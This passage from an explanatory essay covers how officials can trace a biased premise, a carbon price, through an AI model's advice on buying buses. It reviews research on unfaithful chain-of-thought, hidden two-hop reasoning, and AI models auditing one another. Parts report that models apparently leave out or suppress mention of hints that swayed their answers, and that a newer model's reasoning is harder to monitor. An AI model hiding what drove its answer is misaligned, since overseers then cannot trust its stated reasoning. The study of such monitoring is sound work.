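Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten sentences inserted into the reasoning had small and unstable effects compared with sentences of similar meaning that the model had produced itself. If an official pastes "carbon costs $80 a tonne" into the model's reasoning, the model may therefore ignore it. It is safer to give the price in the question and check that the model used it.

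Editing a written step can also make the answer seem more dependent on that step than it is. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, lookup puzzles in which each step names an invented item. The final answer changed as predicted 88 percent of the time when they replaced the item in the text, and 77 percent of the time when they left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activity at that step. They conclude that editing the text overstates the dependence, perhaps because the model rereads the altered line. However, replacing the internal activity for the original fact in the question worked only 83 percent of the time, so part of the gap may come from the limits of this method.

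In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) use only the model's internal activity to detect mistakes in its reasoning. They map which parts of Llama 3.1 8B influence one another during a step, and train a classifier to recognise the patterns that accompany mistakes. Given one wrong and one right arithmetic step, the classifier rated the wrong one more likely to be a mistake about 92 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the best alternative method. On school word problems the figure was 70 percent, and the patterns differed between kinds of task. Zhao and colleagues say the method needs too much computation for routine use.

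| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for each step's premises | The full written reasoning | Premises the model used but did not write down |
| Checking steps with a solver | Steps that translate into formal logic | A biased premise from which the conclusion does follow |
| Changing a premise and rerunning | Many runs, and a premise to change | A premise whose effect another reason hides |
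| Analysing internal activity | Full access to the model, and a lot of computing | Which premise a mistake came from |

Chen and colleagues found that, in March 2026, OpenAI and Google gave both users and developers only summaries of their models' written reasoning, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral provided all of it. Without the full reasoning, the official can still change a premise and compare the final answers.

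### A procedure for the bus recommendation

Reading is a good way to find premises worth changing, and changing them shows which ones matter. A person or a model could combine the two as follows:

1. **List the premises.** For each conclusion, write down every claim, figure and value judgment that it uses directly. For the net benefit, these are the $12 million of extra cost, the $8 million of operating savings, the 40,000 tonnes and the price of $200 a tonne.
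2. **Mark those in the home domain.** The documented bias concerns the harm that carbon does, so mark the price. The tonnage is also about emissions, but it measures how much carbon the buses avoid rather than how much harm it does.
3. **Follow the links forward.** The price leads through the net benefit to the advice about the buses and the library.
4. **Vary the marked premises.** Ask for the whole recommendation again at $160 and at $80, which lie on either side of the break-even price. Run each version several times, and the original too, so that random variation doesn't look like an effect. Check which price the model used each time.
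5. **Report what changes.** Include the conclusions that had no link to the price.

If the model reasons as the example assumes, the results would be:

| Conclusion | Path from the price? | At $160 | At $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit of $4 million | Yes | $2.4 million | Loss of $0.8 million |
| Buy the buses | Yes | Same | Keep the diesel buses |
| Postpone the library | Yes | Same | No need to postpone |
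| The battery covers 220 km | None found | Same | Same |

The battery claim is worth including because it tests the list of premises. If the model gave a shorter range whenever the carbon price was low, the reading would have missed a link between the two.

Changing one premise at a time can also hide an effect. Suppose the model overrates the harm from exhaust fumes too, and either harm alone is enough to justify the buses. Lowering one figure could then leave the conclusion unchanged, so the official should lower both together as well as separately.

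### Policy steps that nobody can verify

Anybody can check the town's calculation that 40,000 times $200 is $8 million. The invented-category puzzles can be checked too, because each conclusion either follows or doesn't. Most policy advice contains steps that can't be settled this way, such as "the new buses will improve the town's image, so residents will tolerate a higher fare". The first half gives some support to the second but doesn't prove it, and reasonable people could disagree about how strong that support is.

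The formal definition of a premise doesn't work for such a step, because it requires earlier steps that together are enough to verify the claim. No such steps exist here, so the claim about fares would have no premises. A logic solver would reject the step unless someone added an assumption strong enough to prove it, such as that residents always tolerate higher fares when a town's image improves. The model may never have relied on an assumption that strong.

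The tax-law questions are an intermediate case, because they involve ordinary language but have written rules. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their tool on legal argument or other subjects where it is unclear what counts as an error. For policy advice, the links a model lists are best treated as suggestions about which premises to vary. Varying a premise still works as a test, because an official can see whether the recommended fare changes without judging the argument for it.

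### Whether a biased model can audit itself

A model that carries out the whole procedure on its own answer would be checking its reasoning with the judgment that is in doubt, as Alicia would be after taking the drug.

In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) had one model check whether another model's steps supported its conclusion, without access to the right answer. The check caught some plain contradictions. In one case, a model worked out that 20 + 25 = 45 but answered 50 because the user had suggested it. When the auditor pointed out the mismatch, the model went back to 45. But in 51 cases about cause and effect, no version of the audit helped, because the reasoning was well structured and led consistently to a biased conclusion. The carbon calculation would be hard to correct for the same reason, since the arithmetic is right in every step that uses the inflated price. About half the errors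 the auditor did detect in the causal questions remained after the model revised its answer.

Some evidence suggests that models are worse at reviewing their own work. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about audio recordings, most of the stronger models found errors less reliably in their own reasoning than in other models' reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 flagged improper shortcuts in 35 percent of its own solutions to science problems and 42 percent of other models' solutions. This is weak evidence of leniency because GPT-5.2's solutions may have been better. Two other auditors flagged only 22 percent of GPT-5.2's solutions.

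Using a different model as the auditor can help, but it is hard to tell in advance which one to choose. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) added misleading cues to questions, such as a claim that most people had chosen option B. Qwen2.5-72B answered, and a second model reviewed its reasoning and gave the final answer. With the cue about popular opinion, Qwen alone was right 83 percent of the time. Review by GPT-4o raised this to 89 percent, but review by Kimi K2.5 lowered it to 40 percent, even though Kimi was the best of the nine models tested at resisting that cue when it answered alone.

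The best auditor also depended on the bias. GPT-4o did well against three of the four cues but didn't help when the user stated a preferred answer, where another model, GLM-5, raised accuracy from 66 to 89 percent. Choosing the auditor separately for each cue gave an average accuracy of 88 percent, compared with 82 percent when GPT-4o audited every cue and 81 percent without an audit. But Wang and colleagues chose the auditors by testing them on questions with known answers, and they assumed that the user knows which bias to expect. The biases they tested also came from cues in the prompt, and a bias that two models had both acquired in training could be harder for either to detect in the other.

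*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) gives a simple formula for how much a shared bias weakens an audit:

auditor's error = λ × judge's bias + unrelated error

Here λ measures how strongly the auditor shares the bias. Suppose the model's carbon price is $40 too high and we ignore the unrelated error. An auditor with λ = 0 would arrive at $160 and report the whole $40, one with λ = 0.5 would arrive at $180 and report half of it, and one with λ = 1 would arrive at $200 and find nothing wrong. An auditor from a different developer doesn't necessarily have a low λ, and the same model can share less of its own bias under a different prompt. Measuring λ requires a reference without the bias, such as a program that can test the claim or a panel of experts. For the carbon price, a published figure might work if the town accepts the assumptions behind it.

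A biased model can still carry out much of the procedure, because most steps don't require it to judge how harmful emissions are. It can multiply 40,000 tonnes by $80 as accurately as by $200. The bias is more likely to matter when the model chooses what to test. If it thinks $200 is about right, it may try prices from $180 to $220 and report that the advice is stable. It may also leave a value judgment that seems too obvious to mention off its list of premises. The officials should therefore decide for themselves which premises belong to the home domain and what range of values to try. They should also compare the model's list of premises with its reasoning before it runs the calculations.

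## Why tracing fails for long chains and unstated steps

The bus calculation is short, and most of its steps are written out. Advice from a reasoning model can run to more than a hundred sentences, and small tracing errors build up over that length. A reader also can't see a dependency that the model never wrote down.

### Missed links and false links

Suppose the carbon price leads to a conclusion through ten inferences, and a person or program tracing the path finds each link with probability 0.9. GPT-4o did about that well on competition maths problems. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding the whole path is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. To find it nine times in ten, the tracer would need to find almost 99 percent of the links.

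False links have the opposite effect, because each one also makes every later conclusion in the chain look exposed. A small graph with two chains of ten conclusions shows both problems. In each chain, every conclusion follows from the one before it. One chain starts from the carbon price. The other starts from the battery size and has nothing to do with carbon. The tracer misses a tenth of the real links. At every conclusion, it also has a one-in-ten chance of drawing a false link directly from the carbon price. A conclusion looks exposed if the tracer has linked it to the carbon price or to another conclusion that looks exposed.

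If pₖ is the chance that the k-th conclusion in a chain looks exposed, then

pₖ = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × pₖ₋₁

with p₀ = 1 for the carbon chain and p₀ = 0 for the battery chain. The table gives the results, along with what would happen if the tracer made only one type of error.

| Position in the chain | Carbon chain, missed links only | Battery chain, false links only | Carbon chain, both errors | Battery chain, both errors |
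|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 90% | 10% | 91% | 10% |
| 5th | 59% | 41% | 69% | 34% |
| 10th | 35% | 65% | 58% | 46% |

When the tracer makes both errors, the tenth conclusion looks exposed 58 percent of the time if it depends on the carbon price and 46 percent of the time if it doesn't, so the result barely helps to tell the two cases apart. With false links alone, a twentieth battery conclusion would look exposed 88 percent of the time. Longer answers also have more pairs of steps that the tracer could wrongly link. An answer with 30 steps has 435 pairs, so wrongly linking just 1 percent of them would add about four false links.

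The independence assumption could be wrong in either direction. For example, a tracer might handle arithmetic perfectly but always miss links that run through a value judgment, so it would find some long paths every time and others never, and running it again wouldn't help. Detection is easier when several paths lead to the same conclusion. If two separate ten-link paths connect the price to a conclusion, the chance of finding at least one is 58 percent.

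Nakamura's test, which changes one premise and looks for changes in the steps, was about as accurate on proofs with five inferences as on proofs with three. But the score counts single links, so it doesn't show that the test traces longer chains equally well. At a recall of 80 percent per link, a tracer would find every link in a five-link path only about a third of the time.

Changing the premise and checking only the final conclusion avoids the multiplication, because it tests the whole path at once. When Nakamura renamed a term in only one premise, later steps changed as well. The scoring counted only direct links, so it treated these indirect changes as false alarms, and precision fell to 60 percent. An official tracing a bias would want to know about the indirect changes.

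Some datasets for testing error detection don't help with tracing errors through long chains, because their labels stop at the first error. PRM800K, a large set of maths solutions that OpenAI published in 2023, works this way. Its labels don't show which later steps used the error or whether the model recovered. Stopping at the first error makes sense if the only question is whether a proof is sound.

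*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes such a recovery. A model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20, overlooking that the first 6 has a leading zero in binary. Later it converted the number to decimal, got 419,430, and worked out that this takes 19 bits. It then noticed the conflict, checked its arithmetic and settled correctly on 19. Labels that stopped at the first error would record the mistake about 20 bits and nothing after it. In the town's case, they would stop at the carbon price, before the library or the battery.

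### Premises too familiar to write down

The town's calculation multiplies 40,000 tonnes by $200, although the buses avoid those tonnes over 15 years. A tonne avoided in the last year therefore counts as much as a tonne avoided in the first. This unstated premise is a judgment about how much the future matters.

Suppose the $8 million of operating savings is also an undiscounted sum over 15 years, while the town pays the extra $12 million at the start. If the town discounts later benefits by 3 percent a year, the net benefit falls from $4 million to about $0.7 million. At 4 percent it becomes a loss of about $0.1 million, which changes the advice. An official who listed the premises from the text would have checked the carbon price but missed the unstated discount rate.

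People leave out premises like this because they seem too obvious to state, so a reader who finds them equally obvious won't notice the gap. Asking the model to list its background assumptions, as LogicTrack does, may reveal some of them. Asking about particular ones, such as "what discount rate did you use?", helps more, but the official has to think of the question.

### Inferences inside the network

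A model can also combine two facts without writing out the steps. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning and test it by asking questions like "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" and telling the model to give only the answer. To answer correctly by reasoning, the model has to identify John Lennon internally and then recall who his wife was.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts so that no model could have seen the answers before. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and three smaller models could recall the separate facts and could usually name the birthplace of Russ's spouse if they wrote out the steps. Without written steps they did no better than chance, although their training had included hundreds of similar two-hop questions with answers.

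Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on a small network they trained from scratch on made-up facts. The network processes text through eight layers in sequence. By the fifth layer, it had identified the middle item, the equivalent of John Lennon. The later layers then had to look up the second fact, but they could do this only for second facts that had also appeared in two-hop training questions. For other facts, the later layers had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into output. Passing the network's results through the same layers a second time largely fixed the problem.

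Models don't always have to write their reasoning down. Balesni and colleagues found that the same models could combine two invented facts without writing out the steps if both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one from ordinary training. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. The strongest models of late 2026 can sometimes chain four or five facts without writing anything.

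The town's request is closer to the cases in which models succeed. The tonnage is in the prompt, and the model's views on carbon come from ordinary training. It could combine them silently and write only that the buses offer "substantial environmental benefits", leaving no price in the text to find. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, by Singh, Le and colleagues, proposes a score for detecting silent reasoning. It measures whether a model given only a question behaves more like it does when told to reason in steps or when told not to. The official might infer from a high score that hidden steps took place, but not which premises they used.

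### Conclusions absorbed ready-made

A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't prove that the model made an inference. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it can answer without working out the year. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

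Policy advice can come from a similar shortcut. Suppose thousands of articles in the training data recommend electric buses, and many of their writers reached this view because they put a high price on carbon. A model could learn the recommendation from these articles without using a carbon price itself. The recommendation would then depend on the carbon price through the writers' reasoning, not through any step in the model's.

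The model's carbon bias doesn't affect such advice, because the model doesn't base it on its own carbon price. The advice could still be just as mistaken, and it is harder to correct because changing the price has no effect on it. If someone asks for reasons, the model may produce a carbon calculation that looks like the basis of the advice but isn't. Varying the price can show that the advice has another basis, but that basis might be a good reason, such as the fuel savings, rather than a borrowed opinion.

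### Whether written reasoning mentions what moved the answer

Researchers can measure how often models leave out an influence by adding one themselves. They put a hint in a question, look for cases where it changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 12 open models, 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, individual models acknowledged it between 40 and 90 percent of the time. The rates were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (36 percent) and to the user's opinion (54 percent). Young cites earlier rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

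These percentages depend partly on who or what judges the cases. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. Rates still vary enough between models to show that the choice of model matters, and Young found that a model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size.

By a simple keyword count, the models referred to the hint in about 88 percent of their reasoning texts but only 29 percent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. Another possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an official who sees only the answer, or a summary of the reasoning, will miss many influences that the full text reveals.

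Injected content can also sway a model whose reasoning never mentions it, and a model can mention the content without being swayed. *Towards Agentic Failure Analysis*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses school maths problems to measure susceptibility, where the injected content turns a correct answer into a wrong one, separately from acknowledgment, where the reasoning refers to the content at all.

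| Model | Susceptibility | Acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.2% | 75.0% |

The two models looked alike on accuracy, but a reader could follow what Claude did with the injected content much more often. But the acknowledgment rates cover all the trials, and the content changed the answer in only about one trial in eighty. Readers can therefore learn little from these rates about how often a model admits being swayed, which is what someone tracing a bias needs to know.

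A model can also mention a hint more easily than a bias, because the hint is in the prompt. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) examines something closer to ordinary bias. It had seven models decide on job candidates, loans and university applicants, changing one detail at a time to see whether the decisions shifted. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, it treated the applicant's debt as too high in one version and wrote that good credit outweighed the same debt in the other. When the decision flipped, it cited religion in 12 percent of its replies.

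Someone extracting premises from those two replies would list the debt in both and find nothing wrong. The bias affected how much weight the debt received, which a list of premises doesn't show. The models did sometimes mention such factors. Arcuschin and colleagues tabulated every factor that was an unmentioned bias in at least one model. In 83 percent of the cases where a model in these tables did not show an unmentioned bias, it was because the model had cited the factor.

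A bias may even pass through wording that seems to carry no information. In *Challenging the Explanation Based on Preceding Tokens* (ACL 2026), Huang, Zhang and Zhang used the prompt "A student listened to Einstein's lecture, and", which the model continued with "he learned the theory of" and then "relativity". They replaced the middle words with "he studied the principle of", which means much the same, and measured how far the probability of "relativity" fell. The log-odds fell by more than 1 in 82 percent of the samples in Llama 2 7B and in 53 percent in a small DeepSeek model.

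Huang and colleagues then replaced Einstein with a person named Lily, which removed the reason to expect relativity. The original wording still made "relativity" more likely than the paraphrase did. In the Llama model, it raised the log-odds by 2.24 on average, which multiplies the odds by about nine. The researchers interpret this as a hidden connotation that carries over from one prompt to another, and they don't rule out that models choose such words on purpose.

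A more ordinary explanation, at least for this example, is that "the theory of relativity" is a set phrase, so "the theory of" would make "relativity" more likely after almost any sentence. The study is also small (all the percentages are multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests as few as 17 samples), and its texts are sentence continuations rather than reasoning. But even the ordinary explanation matters for tracing. If a model writes "the climate cost of diesel" where it could have written "the price of diesel", the phrase may make later sentences more likely to support the electric buses without being a premise of any of them.

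Tracing isn't necessarily easier with newer models. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Evidence from resampling, internal activity and training data

If the text leaves out what influenced the answer, researchers can look for dependencies in other ways. Bogdan and colleagues measure how much each sentence in a piece of reasoning matters. They have the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compare the final answers. From the first set, they discard continuations that begin with much the same sentence, because these don't show what happens without it.

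They applied this to 20 solutions to ten hard maths problems. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answer more than sentences that did calculations. In the binary problem, accuracy jumped when the model decided to convert the number to decimal, and the later calculations mattered less because they followed almost automatically from that decision. In the town's case, the most influential sentence might be "let me start with the environmental benefits", which contains no figure for an official to check.

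Resampling can show that a written sentence changed the answer, but it can't find unstated steps. It can also underestimate a sentence's effect when the model would have reached the same answer another way. It takes a lot of compute too, because the average solution had 144 sentences, and generating 100 continuations for each means more than 14,000 per solution. Bogdan and colleagues also traced links between sentences by blocking the model's attention to one sentence and seeing which later ones changed. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences close together.

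Attribution graphs, the maps of internal influence that Zhao and colleagues used to detect mistakes, can reveal steps the model doesn't write down. The researchers also used one to correct a mistake. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied by 7 too early. The graph showed an unusually active internal feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and reran the step, the model added the second 7 before multiplying and got the right answer, 147.

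This is good evidence that the feature caused the mistake, but it is a single case, and multiplication is easy to recognise. A concern for the climate may be spread over many features, none of which has an obvious label. The graph also describes a modified copy of the model, in which simpler components replace some of the originals. The analysis keeps only the parts that account for most of the influence, so it could drop a weak bias. Each graph covers one step, so following a long chain would mean joining many graphs, and each could miss links in the same way.

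For conclusions absorbed ready-made, the place to look is the training data. An influence function estimates how much an answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more:

influence of document z ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L(z, θ) is the model's prediction error on the document, and its gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the document would move the parameters. H is the curvature of the total training error, which determines how far they would move. ∇f converts that movement into a change in f, the log-probability of the answer. Like the first-order formula for the carbon price, this formula holds only for small changes. For a language model, H is too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it.

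If the documents with the most influence on "buy the buses" recommended electric buses, the model probably absorbed the recommendation. If they were about the damage from carbon, it is more likely that the model worked something out from that. But an influence function ranks documents and doesn't identify premises. When thousands of articles make the same recommendation, each may have almost no influence, because the others would have had the same effect without it. A town also couldn't run the calculation, which requires the training data and the model's parameters, because developers of commercial models rarely release either.

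### What to do when no path turns up

Failing to find a path is weak evidence that there isn't one, especially if the path would be long. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a conclusion rests on the carbon price, and a tracer that catches 90 percent of links finds no path. The chance falls to about 8 percent if any such path would have two links, but only to about 22 percent if it would have ten. The official still has three options, each with a drawback.

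One method is to vary the suspected premise and see whether the conclusion changes, which works even if the model never writes the premise down. If the effect is large, a handful of runs will show whether the advice reverses at $80 a tonne, but small effects take many more. Arcuschin and colleagues used up to 2,500 applications for each factor to find shifts of a few percentage points. If a bias raised the share of runs that recommend the buses from 50 to 54 percent, the town would need about 2,400 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The official also has to guess which premise to vary.

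The model may also fail to reason from the new premise. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) reports that when premises contradict what models have learned, they get sidetracked by recalling the conflicting facts. Accuracy improved when the prompt had the model first acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual. An official who wants to know what follows from a price of $20 should therefore state that the price is an assumption.

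The official can also check a conclusion without knowing how the model reached it, by looking for another derivation that avoids the home domain. For the buses, one such derivation is that the $5 million state grant and the operating savings cover the extra cost. For the battery claim, the best check is to borrow a bus and drive the route.

But such a derivation may not exist, because some questions are about values from the start. If the official asks the biased model to find one, the model may search harder for arguments that favour the buses. An unstated premise can also appear in the new derivation. The argument from the grant still counts savings in the fifteenth year in full, which is a serious problem if the bias concerns how much the future matters. At a discount rate of 3 percent, those savings are worth only about $6.4 million, and the town ends up about $0.6 million short.

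The last resort is a modest general discount, which means trusting all the model's conclusions a little less. The chance of a hidden path gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose the model's conclusions of some kind are normally right 90 percent of the time, and there is a 22 percent chance that this one has a hidden path from the carbon price. If the official treats any conclusion with such a path as a coin toss, the probability that this one is right is

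0.78 × 0.90 + 0.22 × 0.50 ≈ 0.81

This discount is probably too large, since many exposed conclusions are still correct. It is also the same for every conclusion, so a sound conclusion that should get 90 percent confidence gets 81 percent, as does one that the bias has left with only a 50 percent chance of being correct.

If the official knows the direction of the bias, they can discount only the conclusions it would favour and still use any advice to keep the diesel buses. Working out which answer a carbon bias would favour takes some thought for the library or the battery, and for many conclusions nobody will be able to do it.
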